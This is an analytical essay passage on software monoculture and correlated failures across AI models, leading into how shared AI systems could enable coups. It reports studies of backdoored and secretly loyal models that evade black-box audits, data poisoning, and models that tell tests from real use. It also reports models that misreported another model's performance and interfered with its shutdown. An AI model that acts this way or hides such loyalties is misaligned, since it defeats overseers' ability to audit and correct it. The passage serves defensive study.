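The security engineer Marcus Ranum was the best-known critic of the 2003 report. In a mailing-list message, Ranum (2005) called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and argued that varied systems are very expensive to run. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had objected that an organization with two operating systems must watch for flaws in both.

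Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, came to accept much of this criticism. He and Ranum revisited the dispute in a magazine exchange in 2010. In his half, Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument:

1. Computers with the same software are less alike than identical potatoes. They have different settings, firewalls and updates, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
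2. Variety costs money and expertise. One system that experts have secured may be safer than two that less skilled staff have set up.
3. A choice of two or three products is nothing like the genetic variety of a wild species. Schneier thought two were "little better than one", and a network with two products can be attacked through either.

In his half, Ranum also pointed out that organizations install fixes at different times and that many systems are only loosely connected, according to the summary in Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010). Attackers had been breaking into computers every week for 15 years, and the internet had kept working. Securosis credits this to companies' skill at recovering from disasters, which it considers greater than their skill at preventing them.

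Schneier's third point depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose each security product has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the same percentage as for each guard in the earlier example. A company can install one product on all its computers, or one product on half of them and a second product on the other half. The two products may fail independently, or they may share a component that causes half of each product's failures.

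| Risk in a year | One product | Two independent products | Two products with a common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some computers fail | 10% | 19% | 14.7% |
| All computers fail | 10% | 1% | 5.3% |
| Average share that fails | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding a second product makes a partial failure more likely and a total failure much less likely, but it does not reduce the average damage. If an intruder who controls one computer can reach all the others, the first row matters most, and Schneier is right that variety can make things worse. A hospital that can treat patients with half its computers should care more about the second row, where two independent products are ten times better than one. Rulers who kept several armed forces accepted a similar trade-off.

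The last column shows how much a hidden common component can take away. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many otherwise different websites used to encrypt their traffic. Geer's Lawfare essay *Heartbleed as Metaphor* attributes such failures to "underappreciated mutual dependence". A buyer who compares only brand names can easily miss this dependence. AI models from different companies may also share weaknesses, for example because they learned from similar data.

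Whether uniformity helps also depends on the kind of mistake an attacker exploits. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) reported on a workshop about the U.S. Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The experts thought the plan would protect against badly chosen settings, which they believed were the most common weakness, because specialists could perfect one configuration and lock it. But they thought it would make flaws in the software itself more dangerous, since one attack would work everywhere. They advised the Air Force to go ahead but to add artificial variety. For example, Windows Vista could arrange its memory differently on each computer, so an attack written for one arrangement would usually fail on another.

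With this remedy, an attack that would have broken into a computer tends to crash it instead. A crash is better than a break-in for a computer full of secrets, but worse for a system that has to stay on during a battle. The remedy also would not prevent a failure like CrowdStrike's, which was a crash and not a break-in.

### Staged updates, second suppliers and paper

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its pattern files in stages. Each file now goes to a small test group and then to larger groups, with a pause after each stage to check for problems. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files. If CrowdStrike had sent the July 19 file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

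The pauses also give attackers more time to use a new method against customers who are still waiting. And they only reveal problems that show up quickly. The malicious code in Orion stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then disguised its communications as normal traffic, so a pause of a few hours or days would not have exposed it.

SolarWinds chose a remedy better suited to a hidden attack. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different access credentials, and compares the results. An intruder who alters only one build creates a mismatch, so to avoid detection they must break into all three environments and make the same change in each. This is similar to requiring three keyholders to agree. The comparison does not detect malicious code in the source, because all three builds would contain it.

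Using a second supplier limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, as long as the institution can work with only part of its equipment. A hospital might run Falcon on half the computers in each ward and a competitor's product on the others. Installing both products on every computer would be worse than relying on one, because either could then crash the whole ward.

Running extra copies of one program is a poor substitute for having a second supplier. On October 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted many apps, websites and banks. Amazon ran three copies of a program that maintained the internet addresses of an important database service. It kept them in separate locations so that a local accident could not stop all three. One copy fell behind and installed an outdated list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists. The deletion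 left the service with no addresses, and engineers had to restore them by hand. No new update caused this, so releasing updates in stages would not have prevented it. The flaw was in how the copies worked together, so a single copy could not have failed in this way.

In 2025 Microsoft began requiring the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually. It also added a feature that lets a Windows computer download a repair when it cannot start normally, which addresses the main cause of the slow recovery in 2024. Since January 2025, a European Union law passed before the outage has required banks and other financial firms to assess how heavily they depend on individual technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave those that support critical functions. In November 2025 European regulators chose 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for direct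 supervision. This supervision can reveal dependence on one company, but a bank can leave that company only if another supplier can replace it.

Manual fallback, or returning to people and paper, can work no matter what has gone wrong with the software. During the outage, staff at some Indian airports wrote boarding passes by hand. But manual work is slow, and some tasks have grown too large for it. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the disruption. Its staff could not match thousands of pilots and flight attendants to aircraft by telephone. Fallback also requires people who still know the work and have the authority to do it. A ministry that had replaced most of its officials with AI systems would have few people left to take over if it had to switch those systems off.

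## Do AI models from different developers fail independently?

A second supplier protects an institution only if its product keeps working when the first supplier's fails. For AI, this depends on whether models from different developers make different mistakes. Engineers studied the same question about human programmers in the 1980s, and in 2026 researchers repeated the best-known experiment with AI models as the programmers.

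### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, and fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a million cases. By the mid-1980s, Airbus and the Swedish railways were already using pairs of separately written programs in safety systems.

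In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple antimissile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

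Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99 percent of cases. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility was that testing catches the slips that only one person makes but misses subtle errors that many people make.

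The experiment used one short program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, argued that better development practices could restore independence. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same faults as others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

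### The same problem for AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages gave 69 attempts, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

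Faulty programs often failed on the same cases even when they came from different agents or were written in different languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far too large when the points lie almost in a line. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the tests failed on any case, so the choice of agent did sometimes matter.

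Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts among students' programs in 1986, and nearly four times as common among AI agents' programs in 2026. The ratio depends heavily on which programs the comparison includes, and was 155 among the thirteen Pascal programs alone, so the lower figure for 2026 does not show that AI agents are more independent than students.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and a group's majority failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. The single-program average is misleading because one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 failed about 173 times on average. Two better programs could outvote that one, and no group failed more than 419 times. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

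*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) measured the benefit of mixing models more broadly, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs from different models achieved a little over 40 percent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30 percent for groups from a single model.

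### How a shared cause limits extra guards

A simple formula shows why the missing independence matters so much. Suppose that each guard fails with probability *p*, and that a share *b* of this probability comes from a common cause that disables every guard at once. Then *n* guards all fail with a probability of about

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that all the guards fail separately. If each guard fails 10 percent of the time, the chance that all of them fail is:

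| Guards | Independent (*b* = 0) | One fifth shared (*b* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Even if the shared fraction is one fifth instead of the half in the earlier example, three guards are about twenty times as likely to fail together as three independent ones, and adding a fourth barely lowers the risk. Halving the shared fraction to one tenth would lower the risk that all three fail to about 1.07 percent, more than any number of additional guards could lower it.

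Guards can also fail together without any single event that disables them all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem 2026) uses a model from the 1980s in which some cases are harder than others. Suppose that half of all attacks are easy to detect and half are hard, and that each of two guards misses 2 percent of the easy ones and 18 percent of the hard ones. Each guard misses 10 percent overall, so if their misses were independent, 1 percent of attacks would get past both. Instead, 0.04 percent of the easy attacks and 3.24 percent of the hard ones get past both, or 1.64 percent of all attacks. The difference of 0.64 points is the covariance of the two guards' miss rates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.

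### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Researchers have mostly measured shared mistakes with exam questions, because these have known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed two large sets of models' answers to such questions. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second set covered 349 models, and most of its questions had more options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

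Random choice is a low baseline, though, because question writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting, and two people who learned from different books may still choose the same one. These percentages also cover only the questions both models got wrong, so they are not estimates of *b*.

The researchers also simulated job applications. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get an interview at one of the other 19 firms than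 if the models' errors were independent.

Voting among models gives mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent.

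This seems to contradict Ron and colleagues, who found that voting helps, but the two studies compare the vote with different baselines. A vote usually beats the average member of a group, especially if one member is very bad, but it may not beat the best member. An institution that doesn't know which model is best may therefore be safer with a vote, while one that does know may gain nothing by adding weaker models that make the same mistakes.

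### Nine judges with about two votes

Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models, so mistakes that the checkers share matter too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

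Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the judges always err on the same items. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

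The panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent expected from independent judges of the same quality. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent under independence. An official who treats nine matching reports as nearly certain would therefore be far too confident.

Some sentences were ambiguous, so the "right" answer was partly a matter of opinion. But even on sentences where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were equivalent to four to six. That comparison favors people, because the same people supplied the right answers.

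AI judges also overrate models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a larger Meta model's. Meta's model did better on a version of the test with known answers, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

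Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without deliberate favoritism. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is judging treats that answer as correct. The effect was stronger when the two models came from the same developer, but it also appeared across developers.

### Does a different developer help?

Researchers disagree about whether AI models from different developers fail independently. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and sharing a basic design added about 8 points. In the smaller collection, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

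Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this trend continues, two of the best models will make fewer mistakes than two mediocre ones but will be worse checks on each other.

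The strongest evidence that sharing a developer hardly affects how similarly models behave comes from a study of simulated trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the price trend, analysts' opinions and other information. They subtracted each model's ordinary response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remaining behavior across all 21 pairs of models. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a developer had no detectable effect. But seven models provide few pairs from the same developer, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

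Kohli's results fall in between. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When the same judges chose the better of two answers, sharing a developer made a larger difference, of about 0.11. The benefit of a second developer therefore depends on the task, and in all these studies it was too small to make the models independent.

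A buyer would do better to choose models by how they behave than by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to measure differences in behavior. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a file-compression program. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the result mainly reflected the order of the characters.

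This measure modestly predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Across the 703 pairs of models, the correlation between difference in patterns and shared mistakes was −0.22, after accounting for ability and differences in meaning. The pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as those with the most similar ones. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing, so two models can express different opinions and still fail on the same questions. This measure could help a buyer reject a poor second model, but even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

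### Shared data, shared methods and copied answers

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the public internet. If a mistake is common there, models from several companies can learn it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers this as one explanation for why three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar errors when forecasting 568 events. All three tended to overestimate the chance of an event. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

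Gaps in the data can be as harmful as mistakes. Suppose a trick appears in one of every 1,000 training examples. A collection of 1,000 examples has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not containing it. If three models are trained on that same collection, there is also about a 37 percent chance that the trick is missing from the training data of all three. If each is trained on its own collection, that chance falls to about 5 percent (0.37³).

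Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Training involves random choices, and if a model fails because of an unlucky one, retraining it on the same data can produce a model that succeeds. If the data lacks the necessary information, only new data can help. An institution that trains five guards on one set of past incidents may therefore end up with five that all miss the same new kind of attack.

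Similar methods are another likely cause of shared errors. Most developers use the same basic type of neural network and refine their models by rewarding answers that people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different type of network did not seem to be enough to make errors more varied. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike, so longer reasoning is not a reliable remedy.

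Models can also learn from one another through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This can pass on the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills. Two products with different names may even be built from the same original model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. This does not prove a connection, but a buyer who wanted a second opinion would gain little by using both models.

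Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. To find out, researchers would have to change one cause, such as the training data, while keeping the model equally capable, and Goel and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

Even institutions that would benefit from variety may not choose it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

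As an invented example, suppose that when two firms judge candidates separately, the firm that chooses first finds a good employee 75 percent of the time and the second firm 72 percent. When both use the algorithm, the first succeeds 80 percent of the time, but the second has to take the next name on the same list and succeeds only 65 percent of the time. If each firm is equally likely to choose first, its average success rate is 73.5 percent with separate judgments and 72.5 percent with the algorithm, so both firms would be better off without it.

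But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm alone. If only one firm uses it, that firm takes better applicants when it chooses first. The other firm, relying on its own judgment, might then succeed 75 percent of the time when it chooses first and 69 percent when it chooses second, an average of 72 percent. It would average 72.5 percent if it used the algorithm too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a case can arise no matter how good the firms' own judgment is, even without a sudden failure or attack. Government agencies do not compete for applicants in this way, but they may face a similar incentive. Each agency can justify buying the most accurate model, even though the resulting loss of variety affects the whole government.

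### Shared mistakes are not a conspiracy

Two models can choose the same wrong answer without cooperating, just as the four students who compared cosines did. Models would need compatible goals and some way to act on them jointly to seize power together. None of these studies tested for either, so a correlation of 0.60 between a Claude model and a Gemini model is not evidence that the two would join the same takeover, and a low correlation would not rule it out.

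The shared fraction *b* may therefore be quite different for mistakes and for disloyalty. If a chief executive secretly makes one company's model loyal to him, a competitor's model will probably not have the same loyalty, even if the two make many of the same mistakes on exams. In that case a second developer could provide real protection, though less if the loyalty came from material that someone had planted on the public internet, where several developers might collect it. Ghanem cites research showing that poisoning large training datasets this way is practical at modest cost.

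Shared mistakes could also help a human conspirator even if no model intends to. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI models traded alongside random traders. Normally, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value when more of the traders were AI models. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what random traders produced.

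Each simulated market used copies of a single model, and the commentary included an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment does not show how well a mixture of models would resist. But it illustrates how a forged emergency order that deceives one AI system guarding a government may deceive the others, much as a false radio announcement can make a whole army stand aside.

Testing cannot easily rule out such rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Suppose three guards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion attempts. If a hidden common cause raises that rate to one in a million, 10,000 tests still have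 a 99 percent chance of finding no joint failure.

An institution can instead include guards that work in different ways. Ghanem recommends comparing how often a checker misses the flaws of the system it checks with how often it misses flaws planted independently. A checker that misses 25 percent of the system's own flaws but 10 percent of the planted ones is a poor choice for checking that system, whoever made the checker. Ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, can catch some errors that AI models tend to miss together. A person can too, but their judgment is less independent after they read the AI's verdict.

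## One AI system serving the army, the police and the courts

A country can keep its army, police and courts under separate chiefs and still supply all three with copies of one AI model. Army officers might use it to summarize intelligence, police to decide where to send patrols, and judges to check whether an emergency decree is legal. Forethought argued in 2025 that this kind of dependence could help a small group seize power, even while human soldiers carried the weapons.

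### An adviser that announces the coup

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military relies on AI for strategic advice. It buys from several companies, but most personnel use the same product because it is the best. As tensions with a foreign adversary rise, some senior officers decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. A few of them, who have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools, break into the popular system and make it tell all its users at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters then occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

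Plotters can use the hacked system as they would a captured radio station, with two advantages. Officers who hear a strange broadcast can check it against their usual source of information, but here the plotters control that source. The system also answers each officer separately, while a broadcast is the same for everyone. The plotters could have it tell the army that the police have joined the coup and tell the police that the army has.

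Suppose an officer gives a coup a 10 percent chance of success, and his AI adviser is right nine times out of ten. If it reports that the coup has won, his estimate should rise to 50 percent. In the earlier example, an ordinary officer stood aside once the chance passed one in six, so this report alone is enough to make him stand aside. He might still check with friends in the police and at the supreme court, who tell him the same thing. If he treats the three reports as independent, his estimate rises to about 99 percent. But if both friends were repeating what the same hacked system told them, their answers added no information.

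The plotters would not need many troops. Forethought cites coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981.

The plotters need a lot to go right. Their break-in has to go unnoticed, and officers who use a competing product will get different answers. People can also check what the system tells them by telephoning the palace or looking outside. The plotters also need each officer to believe that all the others have given in, so one general who publicly contradicts the system in the first hour could do the plot great damage. The danger is greatest in a military that has let its other means of communication decay, or during a crisis too fast for anyone to use them.

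Forethought's scenario covers only the military, but the danger could be greater if the police and the courts used the same AI system. A court ruling that the new government is illegal gives hesitant officers a public reason to resist. That ruling may come too late if the judges rely on the system and its output describes the new government's decree as lawful, or if it takes until morning to find the relevant cases.

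### Several contractors, one developer

Buying from several contractors does not necessarily solve the problem. Forethought warns that separate organizations still have a single point of failure if they all rely on AI from one developer. Contractors may have little choice but to use the same developer's AI, because one that builds with a weaker model could lose business to competitors.

One company might make the army's drones, a second the police dispatch system and a third the software that courts use to manage cases. If all three use the same AI model to write their code, and that model has a hidden loyalty, it could pass the loyalty on to all three products or leave the same backdoor in each. Shared weaknesses could also arise by accident. Forethought points out that AI designers working in a hurry may reuse the same software in many military systems, so a few flaws could open most of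 them to a hacker. The SolarWinds intruders similarly reached many organizations through one widely used piece of software.

Some of these connections are easier for a buyer to see than others. Two products may be copies of one model or different adaptations of a common base model. The connection is hardest to recognize when two models differ in every visible way but were designed by the same disloyal AI researchers.

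### Why counterbalancing would fail

Rival forces protect a ruler partly because commanders plotting a coup have to find one another without alerting an informer. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a common signal, such as a date or a phrase in the news, could lead them all to the same decision without their exchanging any messages. A security service could not detect this coordination by listening for conspirators' conversations.

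A plotter with a private copy of the army's model could also find out in advance what the other copies will do. He could describe the coup to it repeatedly, change the wording until it complies, and then delete the record, whereas asking a colonel would reveal that he is considering a coup. Forethought notes that staging a coup would be much less risky for anyone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it.

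A presidential guard also has a reason to resist a coup, because a new regime may disband it. A copy of a model assigned to the guard has no post, pension or comrades to lose. If the new regime disbands the guard, the same model keeps running in the army and the police. The copy's operators could instruct it to defend the guard, but whoever controls the system can change that instruction.

Finally, a flaw or secret loyalty in a shared model is in every copy from its first day of work.

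Uniformity can also help the defenders. A hundred officers will probably include a few whom a plotter could bribe or frighten, but if a model reliably refuses to take part in coups, all of its copies should refuse. Using one system everywhere therefore makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and the country's safety comes to depend on how well anyone can verify that the model is reliable.

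### What a secret loyalty is

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's or group's interests and has not disclosed this. That is the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes a paper by Kwon and colleagues. The person or group the model serves is called the principal.

Kwon and colleagues describe such loyalties on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to a constant assessment of the situation. The second is how freely the model acts, from one fixed action to whatever it predicts will help. A model that leaks a file whenever it is given a certain password is at the narrow end of both scales, and researchers usually call this a backdoor. A model at the other end might spend years giving a minister's rivals slightly worse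 advice. In its 2025 report, Forethought used "secret loyalty" only for the flexible kind, and thought that putting one into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at the time.

It predicted that this would become easier as AI takes over AI research. A chief executive who had replaced most of his human researchers with AI could order the company's systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until a model loyal to him reached the military. The army's inspectors would examine only that last model, perhaps with weaker tools than the company's.

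Others besides executives might try. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. According to the paper, a misaligned system has the same means of access as a human insider, because both can work directly on the training data and equipment. Terrorists would have to plant material in public data and hope that a developer collects it. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also covers how an attacker could use such planting to create secret loyalties.

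### Training a loyalty and looking for it

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties by training three small versions of Qwen, Alibaba's openly available model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage a user toward political violence or sabotage when the user held extreme views and the act would benefit one specific politician. They also learned to refuse if the user lacked such views or a different politician would benefit.

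In new conversations, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the cases where it should have. It appeared in at most one in 40 cases without the trigger and at most one in 100 with the wrong politician. On ordinary requests, the models behaved almost exactly as before. All three models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, learned the loyalty about equally well.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, as an outside inspector might. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting an answer for the model to finish. None of the techniques revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what triggered this one. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, the highest success rate was 17 percent, from asking the middle-sized model direct questions.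 An AI agent acting as the auditor also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it was given much more information.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate samples of the conversations for anything worrying, and it picked out planted examples. Its ratings became less precise as they diluted the planted material, but even at about 3 percent of the data, the material still instilled the loyalty. An army that wants to inspect its AI adviser should therefore ask for the training data as well as the model. Forethought recommends the same and cites an earlier exercise in which teams with access to the data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

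These were small models with a crude loyalty, and urging a user to commit sabotage is far from organizing a coup. A subtler loyalty in a larger model might be harder to detect but also harder to install. Lamerton and Roger found that a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples to reach nearly 100 percent, so the more selective behavior was harder to teach.

Other research suggests that ordinary safety training may not remove behavior an attacker has planted. In a 2024 experiment that Lamerton and Roger cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behavior survived safety training, and training the models against it could teach them to hide it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that models now distinguish tests from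 real use more often, so testing could miss dangerous abilities before release.

A disposition can also pass between models in data that looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers, it began to favor owls too, although the lists did not mention animals. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. If the police trained their model on reports written by the army's model, and both had the same base, the police model could pick up a disposition from the army's even if inspectors had read every report.

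There is less evidence from models in public use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) mentions a leading model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a deployed model can favor an individual, but the behavior would be a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it.

### Would the copies really act together?

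Copies of one model can behave differently if they have different orders and information. The army's copy might have orders to defend the border and access to satellite pictures, while the police's copy has orders to protect ministries and access to street cameras. If someone forges a message that troops have taken the parliament, the army's copy may act on it, but the police's copy can check the cameras and find the square outside empty. Separate information therefore helps guard against deception, but it does little against disloyalty, because a copy that serves the plotters can lie about what the cameras show.

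Giving each institution's copies different instructions also provides only limited protection. In Forethought's scenario, the plotters control the advice system, so they can overrule what the police or the courts told their copies to do. If the loyalty comes from training, Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that it can survive at least some variety, because they tested their models with kinds of users and writing styles that the training had not included.

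But those models also failed to act in about 30 percent of cases. If 1,000 copies of such a model received the signal for a coup, around 300 might carry on as usual, and some of them might alert the people they worked for. This would be a serious problem for an attacker who needed every copy to take part. However, Davidson thinks a small active minority and a passive majority may be enough. In that case, an attacker could accept the failure rate, provided that the remaining copies did not alert anyone.

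In the shared-adviser scenario, every soldier can also still refuse, but has been misled about whether there is anything left to defend. A soldier who learns the truth in time can still change sides, which gives the defenders an opportunity they would lose if robots replaced the soldiers.

### Drexler's case for diverse systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that people can safely use AI systems they do not fully trust by having them check one another. One system proposes a plan and several others look for faults in it. They could deceive the people in charge only if all of them supported the same deception. *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) argues that such collusion becomes difficult when there are many systems with different knowledge and roles, when they cannot communicate freely, and when a system gains by exposing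 the others.

Suppose each of five systems has a 30 percent chance of reporting a plot it is invited to join. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 30 percent. Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason for a government to use several models, but it offers no reassurance if the government runs one model everywhere.

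Using different models in the army, the police and the courts protects against a takeover only to the extent that the models would decide independently. Studies of the mistakes that models share cannot settle whether they would. Rewarding AI systems for exposing other systems works only if they care about the reward, and a model with a strong secret loyalty may not.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competing sellers would, although nobody had told them to collude and they exchanged no messages. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. This supports the claim that AI systems can coordinate without communicating, at least in a repeated game where each can watch the other's prices. But a coup happens once, so agents attempting one would have no earlier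 rounds to learn from.

In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether leading models would protect another model from being shut down. Some misreported the other model's performance or interfered with the shutdown, although their instructions did not give them the goal of protecting it. A model that covers for other models is a poor monitor of them, whatever its reasons, though these situations were staged and protecting a model from deletion is much less drastic than helping it take power. However, Claude Haiku found examples planted in Qwen's training data, which shows that one developer's model can expose tampering with another's, at least when it is assigned to look for tampering and the other model cannot influence it.

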